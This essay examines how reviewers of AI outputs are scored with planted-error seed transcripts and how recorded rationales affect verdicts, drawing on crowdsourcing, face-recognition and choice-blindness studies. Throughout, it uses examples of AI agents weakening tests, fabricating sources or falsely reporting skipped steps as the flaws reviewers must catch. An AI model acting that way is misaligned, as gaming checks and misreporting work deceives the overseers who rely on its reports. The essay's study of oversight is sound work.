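One response to the shortage is to do without human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used language models for every member of a Delphi panel and for the mediator, and gave each expert a different persona. Researchers can repeat such an elicitation exactly, or change one piece of evidence and see how the estimates move. Repetition tests consistency, but a panel of copies could agree and still be wrong. Researchers can check the panel's accuracy with little effort by asking it hundreds of seed questions, provided that the answers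 were not in the models' training data.

### Seed questions for reviewers of AI outputs

People who review AI outputs are easier to score than people who forecast AI risk, because reviewers judge many similar items and someone can find out the truth about some of them. An employer could score reviewers on outputs with planted errors or on real cases that an investigation later settles.

The organisers plant errors by altering transcripts that they have checked thoroughly. They might weaken one test, invent a source, or state in the final report that the agent did a step it skipped. They mix the altered transcripts with untouched ones in the ordinary queue, and reviewers give a probability for each as usual. The correct answer is available immediately for every planted case, including those the reviewer would have approved. This would give reviewers the quick, clear feedback that transcript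 review mostly lacks.

The method measures how well reviewers find the errors that the organisers thought of. An inserted flaw may be cruder than a natural one, and reviewers may learn to recognise the organisers' insertions instead of the agent's own errors. Untouched transcripts can also contain flaws that nobody noticed, in which case a reviewer who spots one loses points for being right. Seeds that contain the same kind of error are correlated. A reviewer who doesn't know how a certain testing library works will miss every error that depends on it, so 50 such transcripts reveal much less than 50 varied ones. Calleo calculates that in Cooke's usual format, if the correlation between any two seeds is at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones. Adding new kinds of error is therefore more informative than adding more of the same kind, however many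 planted cases a reliable score requires.

Settled cases avoid the artificiality because they come from the work itself, and reviewers can't tell in advance which ones will be scored. For example, if a repair fails in use and an engineer traces the failure to a weakened test, the probability that the reviewer wrote six months earlier can be given a Brier score. The expert who re-examined 30 recorded successes of computer agents and found eight failures was in effect producing seed answers for whoever had judged those runs. However, settled cases arrive slowly, and the truth emerges only for some outputs, often the ones that had already aroused suspicion.

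The Brier score suits these yes-or-no judgments. An employer who prefers Cooke's model can instead ask for quantities, such as how many of the next 200 transcripts from a given agent contain a fabricated result, and then have specialists examine all 200. In either case, the specialists should not see the reviewer's number until they have reached their own conclusions, just as the clinicians who re-examined the nurses' suspicions did not see the Worry Factor.

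## Recording reasons next to a verdict

To check a particular verdict, a colleague needs the reviewer's reason for it, which scored probabilities don't provide. Researchers call this reason a rationale. Reviewers give it either by marking the passages that support the verdict or by explaining the verdict in free text.

### Marked passages and free text

Suppose the reviewer of the coding transcript highlights an edit in which the agent changed a test's expected result from 12 to 11. A colleague can go straight to that line instead of reading the whole transcript. Software can confirm that the highlighted passage occurs in the transcript and measure how much two reviewers' highlights overlap. But the highlight does not show what is wrong with the edit. The agent may have changed the test to match faulty code, or it may have corrected a mistake in the test.

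A free-text reason such as "the right answer is 12, and the agent changed the test to hide that its code returns 11" contains two claims that a colleague can test. Reviewers can also use free text to report that something is missing, for example that the agent never ran the full set of tests. Free text is harder to process in bulk, because two people can give the same reason in different words, and some will write only "poor quality".

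Highlighting began as a way to train software. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked people to mark the phrases in film reviews that showed whether the writer recommended the film. They wanted to show a text classifier which words had mattered so that it could learn from fewer examples. With their largest training set, the highlights raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

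Four people highlighted some of the same reviews. Between 76% and 91% of each person's highlights overlapped with one by somebody else, so people tend to find the same evidence, but they can read it in opposite ways. One annotator marked four passages as signs of a positive review, and another marked parts of the same four to support a negative verdict, which was wrong. One of the passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Someone who saw only the highlights would think the two annotators agreed.

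### What happens to verdicts when people must give reasons

Writing a reason takes time, but it is hard to invent one without reading the material. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues tested both effects in *Why Is That Relevant* (2016), using workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search topic, such as dogs for adoption. Five workers judged each of 700 pages without giving a reason. In a second version, five workers per page also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support their verdict. The researchers compared the results with official labels from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations organised by the US standards agency.

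| | Verdict only | Verdict and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

These figures were calculated without using the excerpts' content, so the improvement came from asking workers for excerpts. McDonnell and colleagues think that the request made workers read more carefully, and that finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes as much effort as doing the job properly. They had no direct evidence of what the workers were thinking.

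Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, checked whether the second version had attracted better workers. By then they had lost more than half of the data. In the rest, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among those who had done at least 20 tasks, so experience does not explain the gain. Pay might explain some of it. Both versions paid five cents, and workers who thought this too little for the extra work could have left, leaving the more conscientious ones. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay may have affected the comparison.

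The small difference in time applies only to the 8% of workers who did 20 or more tasks, though they did about half of the work. Most of the annotators in the film-review study took roughly twice as long when they had to highlight passages, and one took more than four times as long. They marked 5 to 11 passages per review instead of pasting one excerpt.

The gain in accuracy probably applies most to preference raters and other people who are paid by the task and can give a hasty answer without consequence. A specialist who already reads the whole transcript has less to gain. The film-review annotators judged 92% to 97% of the reviews correctly, with or without highlighting, which left little room for improvement.

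McDonnell and colleagues also showed the first worker's verdict and excerpt to other workers, who could confirm or change the verdict. These reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. This implies a final accuracy of 96%, the figure the researchers report for one worker and four reviewers combined. They report 85% for one worker and one reviewer, so a single reviewer may correct fewer errors. No group saw the verdict without the excerpt, so the experiment also can't show how much the excerpt helped reviewers correct errors.

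In some cases, an excerpt recorded next to a verdict can reveal a mistake. One worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" for someone who wanted to adopt a dog, but pasted in an advertisement for rescue dogs. The worker had most likely clicked the wrong button, and without the excerpt the rating would have looked like their actual opinion. A second worker changed the verdict.

The team also ran a pilot study with a different set of official labels, which had no reasons recorded. The workers agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but not with the labels. The researcher studied the labels closely and could not work out why the official judges had chosen them, so the team stopped using that set. The colleague who finds only the word "reject" on file has the same problem.

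Excerpts are much better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. A passage about dog adoption is enough to show that a page is relevant, but a passage about pigs does not rule out a mention of dogs elsewhere on the page. Workers who judged a page irrelevant often pasted in a summary of its main content, and some just wrote "N/A". Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for excerpts only with positive verdicts, but feared that workers would then choose "not relevant" to avoid the extra work.

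Approvals of AI outputs are usually harder to support with an excerpt than rejections. One weakened test can justify rejecting a transcript, but no single passage shows that the transcript is free of flaws. Requiring reasons only for rejections makes approval the easier choice for a reviewer in a hurry. It would be more useful for reviewers to describe in free text what they checked before approving.

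Using overlap between excerpts as a sign of quality has had mixed results. When McDonnell and colleagues discarded judgments whose excerpts had little in common with the others, the accuracy of five workers' combined judgments rose from 92% to 96%. But the same filter lowered accuracy in a larger follow-up with about 25,000 judgments, *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018). A reviewer who marks an unusual passage may have been careless or found something the others missed.

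### Asking people to judge their own reasons later

When reviewers write down their reasons, they can also be asked weeks later whether those reasons still seem sound. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues built a dataset around this idea in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Their annotators did natural language inference, deciding whether one statement follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). People often disagree on this task, sometimes because both readings are reasonable and sometimes because one person has made a mistake. It is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

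In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote one sentence to explain each label. They could give an item more than one label, and produced 1,933 pairs of a label and an explanation. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs without names and judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, gives the gap between the rounds as two months.

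One item stated that newspapers might charge only 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints. The annotators had to decide whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5:

| Label | Explanation | Author, in round two | Other three annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The text gives only the lowest price | Accepts | All accept |
| Neutral | The text does not give the maximum cost | Accepts | All accept |
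| Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | Rejects | All reject |
| Contradiction | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5" | Rejects | Two accept, one rejects |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still accept their own explanation. Both "entailment" and "contradiction" are therefore errors here, although two other annotators found the case for "contradiction" reasonable. If the person who chose "contradiction" had still accepted their own explanation, the item would have kept two labels, and the disagreement would have counted as a real difference of interpretation.

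Annotators stood by 89% of the pairs they had written, and a majority of the other annotators accepted 83%. In 188 of the 500 items, annotators later judged at least one of their own labels wrong. This is a high rate, but the team deliberately chose the items from a collection on which people were known to disagree.

Agreement between annotators, measured on a kappa-like scale, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the team removed the pairs that the annotators who wrote them had rejected. It reached 0.69 when the team kept only the pairs that colleagues accepted, but some of that rise is automatic, since this filter removes the labels that other people dispute. The average number of different labels per item is more informative. It fell from 1.76 to 1.50 when annotators withdrew their own mistakes, so much of the disagreement remained after they reconsidered.

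The method has two weaknesses. Authors read their colleagues' explanations while they judged their own, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague persuaded them rather than because they noticed a mistake. They also overlooked problems that others saw. Of the 153 "neutral" pairs that failed a check, 92 failed only because colleagues rejected them. The second round took each person about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first.

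An employer could use the same procedure on a sample of AI transcripts. It would have helped show whether the rater who gave two very different scores to the answer about Kanye West had made a mistake, and so would reject the earlier explanation, or was torn between two views, and so would accept both. But the second round only tests whether a reason still convinces people, so if all four reviewers share a misconception about a testing library, they will approve each other's explanations.

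*From Ground Truth to Measurement* describes explanations written during labelling as a record of the annotator's reasoning at the time, rather than a later rationalisation. Writing the explanation immediately prevents forgetting, but the electric-shock experiments that Polanyi described show that the stated reason may still not be the real one.

### Same label, different reasons

The explanations in VariErr also show that people can choose the same label for different reasons. In one item, the first statement was that "they" had made little effort to convert people in Asia to Christianity or to expand their territory, despite the Jesuit presence there, and the second was that the Jesuits had helped to do both. All four annotators chose "contradiction", so a count of labels would record four equal votes. But three of them mentioned the lack of effort to convert people, while the fourth mentioned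 only territory and in the second round was no longer sure that this explanation made sense.

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, therefore trained a model on the same data to predict each annotator's explanation as well as the label. Differences hidden behind a shared label matter to an employer when the material under review changes. Two reviewers may both reject a transcript, one because the agent weakened a test and the other because the final report was too long. They will disagree when an agent weakens a test and reports it briefly.

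Some of the variation between explanations is just personal style. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that VariErr's four annotators differed consistently in how long their explanations were and how often they used the first person or words like "might". A classifier that saw one label and explanation, with most of the item's content subtracted, identified the annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 96% of the time when it saw an average of 50 annotations from the same person.

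In a small team, readers may recognise a reviewer's writing style even when names are removed, and they may judge a senior colleague's explanation more kindly. Comparing rationales by their wording also risks measuring writing habits, because a reviewer who always writes "might" is not necessarily less sure than one who never does.

### Comparing stated reasons with the truth

Most rationale datasets can't be used to check whether people's reasons are good, because nobody knows the right answer independently. Detecting AI-written text is an exception. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed people articles that were either written by humans or generated by a language model from the title of a human-written article. For each article, people gave a verdict, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the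 clues they had used and explained their verdict in a paragraph. They received no training and never learned which verdicts were right.

Nine people judged the first 60 articles. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing identified 57% of the AI-written articles but also labeled about 52% of the human-written ones as AI, so they were close to guessing. The other five, who often used language models to write or edit, identified 93% of the AI-written articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human-written ones. These five went on to judge 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about one.

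The reviewers' explanations distinguished experts from non-experts well, while their confidence barely did, at 4.4 for experts and 4.0 for non-experts. Non-experts treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experts looked for particular words that the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but people made more errors. They attributed any neutral tone to AI, so they mistook many human-written articles for AI output. Someone who knew how the articles had been produced could have seen from these reasons that the non-experts' verdicts were unreliable and told them what to change.

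The explanations also help show why good reviewers fail on new material, whereas verdicts alone would show only that they failed. One expert relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary but did not know which words Anthropic's Claude overuses. On articles by Claude, this expert's detection rate fell to 80%, and false accusations rose from none to 30%. Another expert caught between 87% and 100% of AI articles in the first three experiments, but only 17% of those from OpenAI's newer o1-pro model, and none when that model's articles were also written to sound human. This expert had taken informality as a sign of a human author.

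This is strong evidence for the value of written reasons, though it comes from nine people and articles of under 1,000 words. Everyone had to explain their verdicts, so the experiment cannot show whether explaining made anyone more accurate. Newer models also write differently, so the clues are probably outdated. The clues reviewers use to catch cheating by agents would become outdated too, and an employer who keeps the reviewers' reasons can see who still depends on them.

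Russell and colleagues also tested whether the experts' reasons were complete enough for someone else to use. They compiled the reasons into a guidebook and gave it to AI models along with the articles. GPT-4o detected 76% of the AI articles with the guidebook and 71% without it. On the o1-pro articles written to sound human, it detected 3%, while the experts' majority vote caught all of them. Either the experts used cues they had not written down, or GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could not apply the written ones. Testing the guidebook on human novices would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

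### Justifications in preference data

Some developers now collect reviewers' reasons along with the comparisons used to train chatbots. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset includes a written justification for each choice, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor with 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a six-point scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better" and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet but were not allowed to use language models.

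The team then kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped any comparison on which even these differed widely. Agreement among the remaining scores was very high (weighted kappa 0.89), partly because of the filtering, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They say that a large disagreement suggests either a very subjective task or annotators who missed something important. The written justifications could help distinguish these cases, but the filter, as described, uses only the scores. It would discard the score of a programmer who noticed a bug that three others had missed, as well as that of someone who clicked the wrong option.

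Reasons can also reveal differences between AI judges that reach the same verdicts. A project called MetaJudge split human justifications from HelpSteer3 into separate points and compared them with AI judges' reasons. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project found that a judge's accuracy can hide how much its reasons differ from the human ones.

### Why a matching reason does not make a verdict right

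PRIMEAPE contains 2,205 comparisons of chatbot responses in seven languages. For each one, a person chose the better response, or declared a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Each comparison took about 12 minutes. Mikhailov and colleagues then had twelve AI models judge the same responses, and tested how clearly the reasons conveyed the verdicts by showing readers only a reason and asking which response it favoured.

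The readers recovered the verdict from 99% of 75 human rationales. People evidently write reasons that match their choices, so a mismatch, like the rescue-dog advertisement next to "not relevant", is a good sign of a slip. But rationales can also match wrong verdicts, meaning here those that differ from one annotator's choice, which a second person had reviewed. When an AI judge gave such verdicts, readers recovered the AI's verdict from 87% of its rationales and the human's from only 2%. A reader who had only these rationales would have had almost no sign that the verdicts were wrong.

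This is because the same misreading produces both the verdict and the rationale, which is true of people as well. Suppose the reviewer of the coding transcript writes "reject: the agent deleted the test for negative numbers". Deleting the test would justify a rejection, but if the agent in fact moved it to another file, the reason and the verdict are both wrong even though they agree. The colleague can discover this only by opening the log.

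Recorded reasons make such checks quicker because the colleague knows what to look for. The colleague must then ask whether the reason is true and whether it is serious enough to justify the verdict, since a reviewer can accurately describe an ugly variable name and still be wrong to reject the work for it. If the reason is false, the verdict may still be right, because the reviewer may have sensed a real problem and misidentified its source. The colleague should therefore look for other faults before overturning the rejection.

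### Reasons drafted by AI

An employer could save reviewers time by having an AI model draft the rationale for them to accept or edit. But Kutlu and colleagues, who considered suggesting excerpts to workers, warned that even good suggestions might lead people to settle for worse evidence than they would have found alone.

Model-written arguments can also change the judgment itself. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from two tests of common sense and selected the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People then rated how plausible each answer was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one of the arguments or both, which produced 3,000 new ratings. The researchers compared these with earlier ratings by people who had seen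 no argument. On the test about social situations, the averages were:

| Argument shown | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible, and arguments against made correct answers seem much less plausible. Even supporting arguments lowered the ratings of correct answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that people who read a defence of something obvious start to wonder whether it is in doubt. On one test, the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers shrank by at least 40% in every condition, so people became worse at telling them apart. On the other, which covered general knowledge of everyday life, the gap fell from 1.94 to between 1.05 and 1.46. Showing arguments for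 and against did not restore the gap on either test.

These were everyday questions that people can answer without help, and the raters were not reviewing anyone's work or signing a rationale. Reviewers with a full transcript can check a drafted reason against the log, which may protect them. But they are often less sure of the answer than people are on common-sense questions, and the PRIMEAPE results suggest that a draft supporting a wrong verdict will rarely hint at the right one.

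Drafts also make the record harder to interpret. If a reviewer accepts the draft "the agent fixed the bug and all tests pass", a colleague cannot tell whether the reviewer checked this or just found it convincing. An employer who wants to use drafts can reduce these problems by having reviewers enter their own verdict and a short reason before seeing the model's draft. The file should keep the reviewer's first entry, the draft and any later changes separately, so that a colleague can see which reasons came from the reviewer.

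## How explaining a judgment can change it

In some tasks, asking reviewers for reasons changes their verdicts, though employers usually assume it doesn't. People who have described a face in words become worse at picking it out, and students who analyse why they like a jam agree less with expert tasters. Even when the verdict stays the same, the recorded reason may be false, because people can justify a choice fluently without knowing what led them to it.

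### Describing a face and then recognising it

In 1990 the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, half spent five minutes writing a detailed description of the robber while the others did an unrelated task. All of them then tried to pick him out of eight photographs. Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean (2014) recount in *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* that 38% of those who had described him chose correctly, compared with 64% of the others. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler named this effect verbal overshadowing.

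Later studies did not always find this effect, so many laboratories repeated the experiment using a plan fixed in advance. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) combined the results in *Registered Replication Report*. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points when people wrote the description right after the video and saw the photographs 20 minutes later. It lowered them by 16 points when people waited 20 minutes after the video, wrote the description and then saw the photographs immediately.

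The laboratories tried both timings because of an oversight. In *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) admits checking the first plan without noticing that it put the delay in the wrong place. The replication team added the original timing before analysing any results. In the more harmful version, people described a face they had last seen 20 minutes earlier, and they chose immediately after describing it. The other version differed in both respects, so the comparison can't show which one causes the harm. A reviewer would meet both conditions by reading a long transcript, turning to other work, filling in a description box from memory and then immediately entering a verdict.

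Witnesses may make fewer correct identifications because they have become more cautious, even if their memory is no worse. The robber was always among the photographs in these experiments, so anyone who answered "not present" was wrong, and the extra errors in the replications were answers of this kind. Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, therefore showed half of their 2,000 participants six photographs that did not include the culprit, a man who stole a handbag from a parked car. Everyone waited 20 minutes, and half then described him.

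| | No description | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–30, chose the thief when he was there | 60% | 44% |
| Aged 18–30, chose a given innocent man when he was not | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Aged 60 and over, chose the thief when he was there | 37% | 20% |
| Aged 60 and over, chose a given innocent man when he was not | 6.1% | 3.6% |

People who had described the thief were less willing to choose anyone, so they caught fewer thieves and accused fewer innocent men. In both age groups, they were also slightly worse at telling thieves from innocent men, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes did find a real loss of that ability in an earlier experiment with the same delay, reported in *The effects of verbal descriptions on performance in lineups and showups*. According to Holdstock and colleagues, descriptions written after the delay in that experiment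 contained more general features that everyone in the lineup shared.

If explaining only makes reviewers more cautious about rejecting work, an employer can compensate by lowering the stated probability of a flaw at which outputs get a second check. If explaining makes reviewers worse at telling flawed transcripts from sound ones, moving that threshold won't restore that ability.

### Why a description might do harm

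One explanation is that people make a poor verbal copy of what they saw, and the copy interferes with the original memory. Hatano, Ueno and colleagues (2015), in *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, drew 64 simple faces that differed in eyes, nose and mouth. The description "slanted eyes, long nose, thick lips" fits eight of them, so someone who relies on it can't tell those eight apart. If this explanation is right, inaccurate descriptions should do more harm. An earlier experiment supports this. The harm was greater when researchers pressed people to write as much as possible, and smaller when they warned people not to guess.

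The other explanation is that describing a face, which people normally recognise as a whole, makes them concentrate on its parts, and they may still be doing so when they see the photographs. Polanyi's batsman similarly misses the ball because he looks at the bat. Describing a different face, such as a parent's, also made people worse at recognising the robber. A bad copy of the robber's face can't explain that, because nobody had described the robber. However, Hatano and colleagues reproduced this result too, using a computer model of face recognition that included only the interference mechanism. The experiments so far do not settle which explanation is right.

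The theories lead to different advice. If the harm comes from inaccurate descriptions, reviewers can protect themselves by writing only what they are sure of. If explaining a judgment changes what reviewers pay attention to, even an accurate description can do harm, and they should read the whole output again before they decide.

### Why intermediates may have most to lose

Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues tested 92 people with different amounts of fencing experience. The novices had never fenced, the intermediates trained twice a week for recreation, and the experts were instructors, top-level fencers or modern pentathletes. In each of seven rounds, participants watched a fencing sequence of about three seconds, repeated so that they saw it four times. They then spent five minutes either describing it or doing a word puzzle before trying to identify it among four similar clips.

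Describing the clip raised novices' accuracy from 70% to 90% and lowered intermediates' from 93% to 81%. Experts scored 97% when they didn't describe the clip and 96% when they did. These scores were so close to perfect that the test could hardly have revealed an improvement or a small loss. Each group also had only 15 or 16 people.

The researchers attribute the pattern to a gap between what people can perceive and what they can put into words. Novices can perceive and describe little, and writing probably helped them divide the sequence into separate moves. Intermediates see more than they can describe. An earlier wine study by Joseph Melcher and Jonathan Schooler fits this account, since describing a wine made amateur drinkers worse at recognising it later but had no significant effect on novices or connoisseurs.

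Melcher and Schooler's mushroom experiment is better evidence about the cause, because they trained the participants themselves. Some participants practised sorting photographs of mushrooms quickly, and others heard a lecture on the mushrooms' structure and visible features. Describing a mushroom then made the first group worse at recognising it and the second group better. By analogy, explaining a judgment may be riskiest for reviewers who have read hundreds of transcripts but rarely discuss them. Teaching them names for the usual ways of weakening a test might help, as the lecture did.

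Evidence from medicine suggests that verbal descriptions can sometimes make even experts' judgments worse. Clinicians usually report fewer features of a case than they later agree are present, which seems to be a reason to want fuller descriptions. In 2004, Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman gave some clinicians complete and accurate descriptions of photographs from dermatology and internal medicine, and had them make a diagnosis from each description before seeing the photograph. Experienced clinicians who did this were then worse at diagnosing from the photographs than experienced clinicians who had started with the photographs.

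The complete list may have led to this result by giving trivial features as much prominence as telling ones. The clinicians may also have stuck to the diagnosis they had already made from the list. Inaccurate descriptions and fading memory can't explain the result, because the descriptions were accurate and the clinicians were diagnosing from the photographs themselves. Unlike the fencers, the clinicians read somebody else's words instead of choosing their own, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. An employer creates a similar sequence by giving reviewers an AI-written summary or a long checklist before they open the log.

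### Analysing the reasons for a preference

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, studied how explaining preferences affects them. In their first experiment, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that trained experts had ranked from good to bad. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote down why they had chosen their university subject. Then they all rated the jams. The ratings of students who had written about their subject correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55. For those who had analysed the jams, the correlation was 0.11, which is almost no relationship.

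The second experiment is closer to reviewing AI outputs because its 243 students worked from written information about university courses. According to the summary in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (2009), students who had not analysed their feelings remembered more of the important information and were more likely to register for highly rated courses.

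Psychologists suggest that people explaining a judgment write down reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, such as how chunky a jam is, and then give those reasons too much weight. Suppose a reviewer senses that an agent's repair is wrong but can only think to write about its clumsy variable names. After writing this, the reviewer may come to see the work as sound but untidy, and accept it.

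A changed opinion isn't necessarily worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that it may be better informed and less impulsive, and an expert's ranking is an odd standard for what a student should enjoy. The 2009 paper also describes a study with an objective standard, in which Halberstadt and Levine asked people to predict the winners of college basketball games. Those who thought about their reasons did worse than those who followed their gut feeling. So the effect extends beyond matters of taste, although this study used a different task from the jam experiment.

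The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book on the unconscious mind, raises two objections to the jam study. First, most students tasted all five jams before writing about any, so they were explaining flavours from memory. In an early version of the study, five people wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five are too few to prove anything. Second, students may have adjusted their ratings to match their reasons because they expected the researchers to check for consistency. Reviewers who know someone will audit their files have the same motive.

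The extract also rejects the stronger claim that people decide better when they stop thinking about a problem. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option, whether they deliberated, decided immediately or did a puzzle before deciding. The jam study is therefore a poor argument for making judgments quickly.

The effect of giving reasons probably depends on the task and on who performs it. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, set out to test whether the effect depends on the kind of task, and later researchers cite their work among studies in which deliberation made numerical answers more accurate. Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), a blog post on this research, says that giving reasons does not distort experts' feelings in the same way, because their intuitions and explicit reasoning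 agree. Asking reviewers for reasons should therefore do less harm when they check an agent's calculation than when they judge whether an essay is moving.

### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

An explanation may be untrue even when giving it doesn't change the verdict. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of the shoppers mentioned position, and they cited differences in quality that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have "little or no introspective access" to their higher mental processes. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that this went too far, and critics consider a clean test of introspection hard to design.

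In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographed faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them why they had chosen the face now in front of them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

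In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI outputs. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. On half of these trials, they then saw the answer they had chosen on a second page and had to justify their choice. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

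One participant judged explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star. They chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet. They praised this second answer for "specific and accurate information" and repeated its claim about brightness. A colleague reading this justification beside that answer would have had no reason to doubt that the participant had chosen it.

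The 91% figure probably overstates how blind participants were to the swaps. The justification page showed only one answer, with no label and nothing to compare it with. Two in five participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and said nothing. A few justifications described the answer the participant had originally chosen, not the one on the screen. The answers were also no longer than 500 characters, and a swap would be harder to hide from a programmer who has spent an hour on a transcript.

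The experiment shows that a specific, fluent reason is weak evidence that the reviewer had that reason in mind when choosing. It doesn't show how many stored verdicts are wrong, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation. Explaining a choice they didn't make may also affect reviewers' later judgments. Wu cites a study in which people carried the false preference for a face into later choices. Employers can avoid such mix-ups by keeping both outputs and the reviewer's choice visible on the page that asks for a reason.

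Trained professionals also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2024) gave judges a case along with statutes and earlier decisions. The judges spent more time on the earlier decisions than on the statutes, and those decisions seem to have influenced their rulings, but the judges rarely mentioned them in their written reasons. They may have been aware of the influence and left it out because judges in China are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a ruling.

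In Liu and Li (2019), *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, judges influenced by an improper factor used a range of legal techniques to justify the result. Reviewers of AI outputs could be in a similar position if their guidelines list the acceptable grounds for rejection. A reviewer with a real concern that isn't listed may pick the closest item, and the record will then show a reason the reviewer never had. Adding "other" or "cannot say why" to the form would reduce the pressure to invent a reason.

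### How a conclusion changes the evidence people report

People who already have a conclusion in mind see different things. This can affect even a reviewer's list of observations, which seems more solid than an explanation because a colleague can check each item. In *Limiting the playing field*, LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues (2004) taught students ten diagnoses that can be made from an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The students then had to report every feature they saw on new traces, each of which came with a suggested diagnosis that was either correct or a plausible alternative. The suggestion strongly influenced which features they reported. Naming three possible diagnoses, instead of leaving all ten open, did not reduce the effect.

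These were beginners, but two members of the team had earlier found something similar among experienced radiologists. They gave expert and novice radiologists difficult chest X-rays, some from healthy patients and some from patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. Each X-ray came with an invented medical history suggesting that the patient was either healthy or had bronchiolitis. The histories changed both the radiologists' diagnoses and the features they reported. The researchers could not tell whether the histories made the radiologists better at separating sick patients from healthy ones or pushed them toward the suggested answer.

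People can reasonably let a conclusion influence how they read the evidence. A faint shadow is more likely to be real in a patient with matching symptoms, and an ambiguous edit deserves more suspicion if the same agent has already weakened a test. But a colleague should not then count the shadow or the edit as independent support for the conclusion. If a reviewer decides that an agent cheated and then lists five suspicious edits, the list may provide much less evidence than separate observations from five people.

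Showing a reviewer an AI judge's opinion before they have read the log could have the same effect as the suggested diagnosis. In a study by Palta and colleagues, participants changed their ratings of everyday answers after reading model-written arguments. All of them had at least an undergraduate degree, so general education did not prevent the effect.

### Thinking aloud is different from explaining

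Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, psychologists who used spoken reports to study problem solving, replied that critics of introspection were treating very different activities as one. People who think aloud say what is already passing through their minds. A reviewer might say, "opening the test file, the expected value was 12, now it's 11". This may slow the reviewer down, but it need not change what they think about next. But people who explain themselves must search for reasons, which brings in information they might not otherwise have considered.

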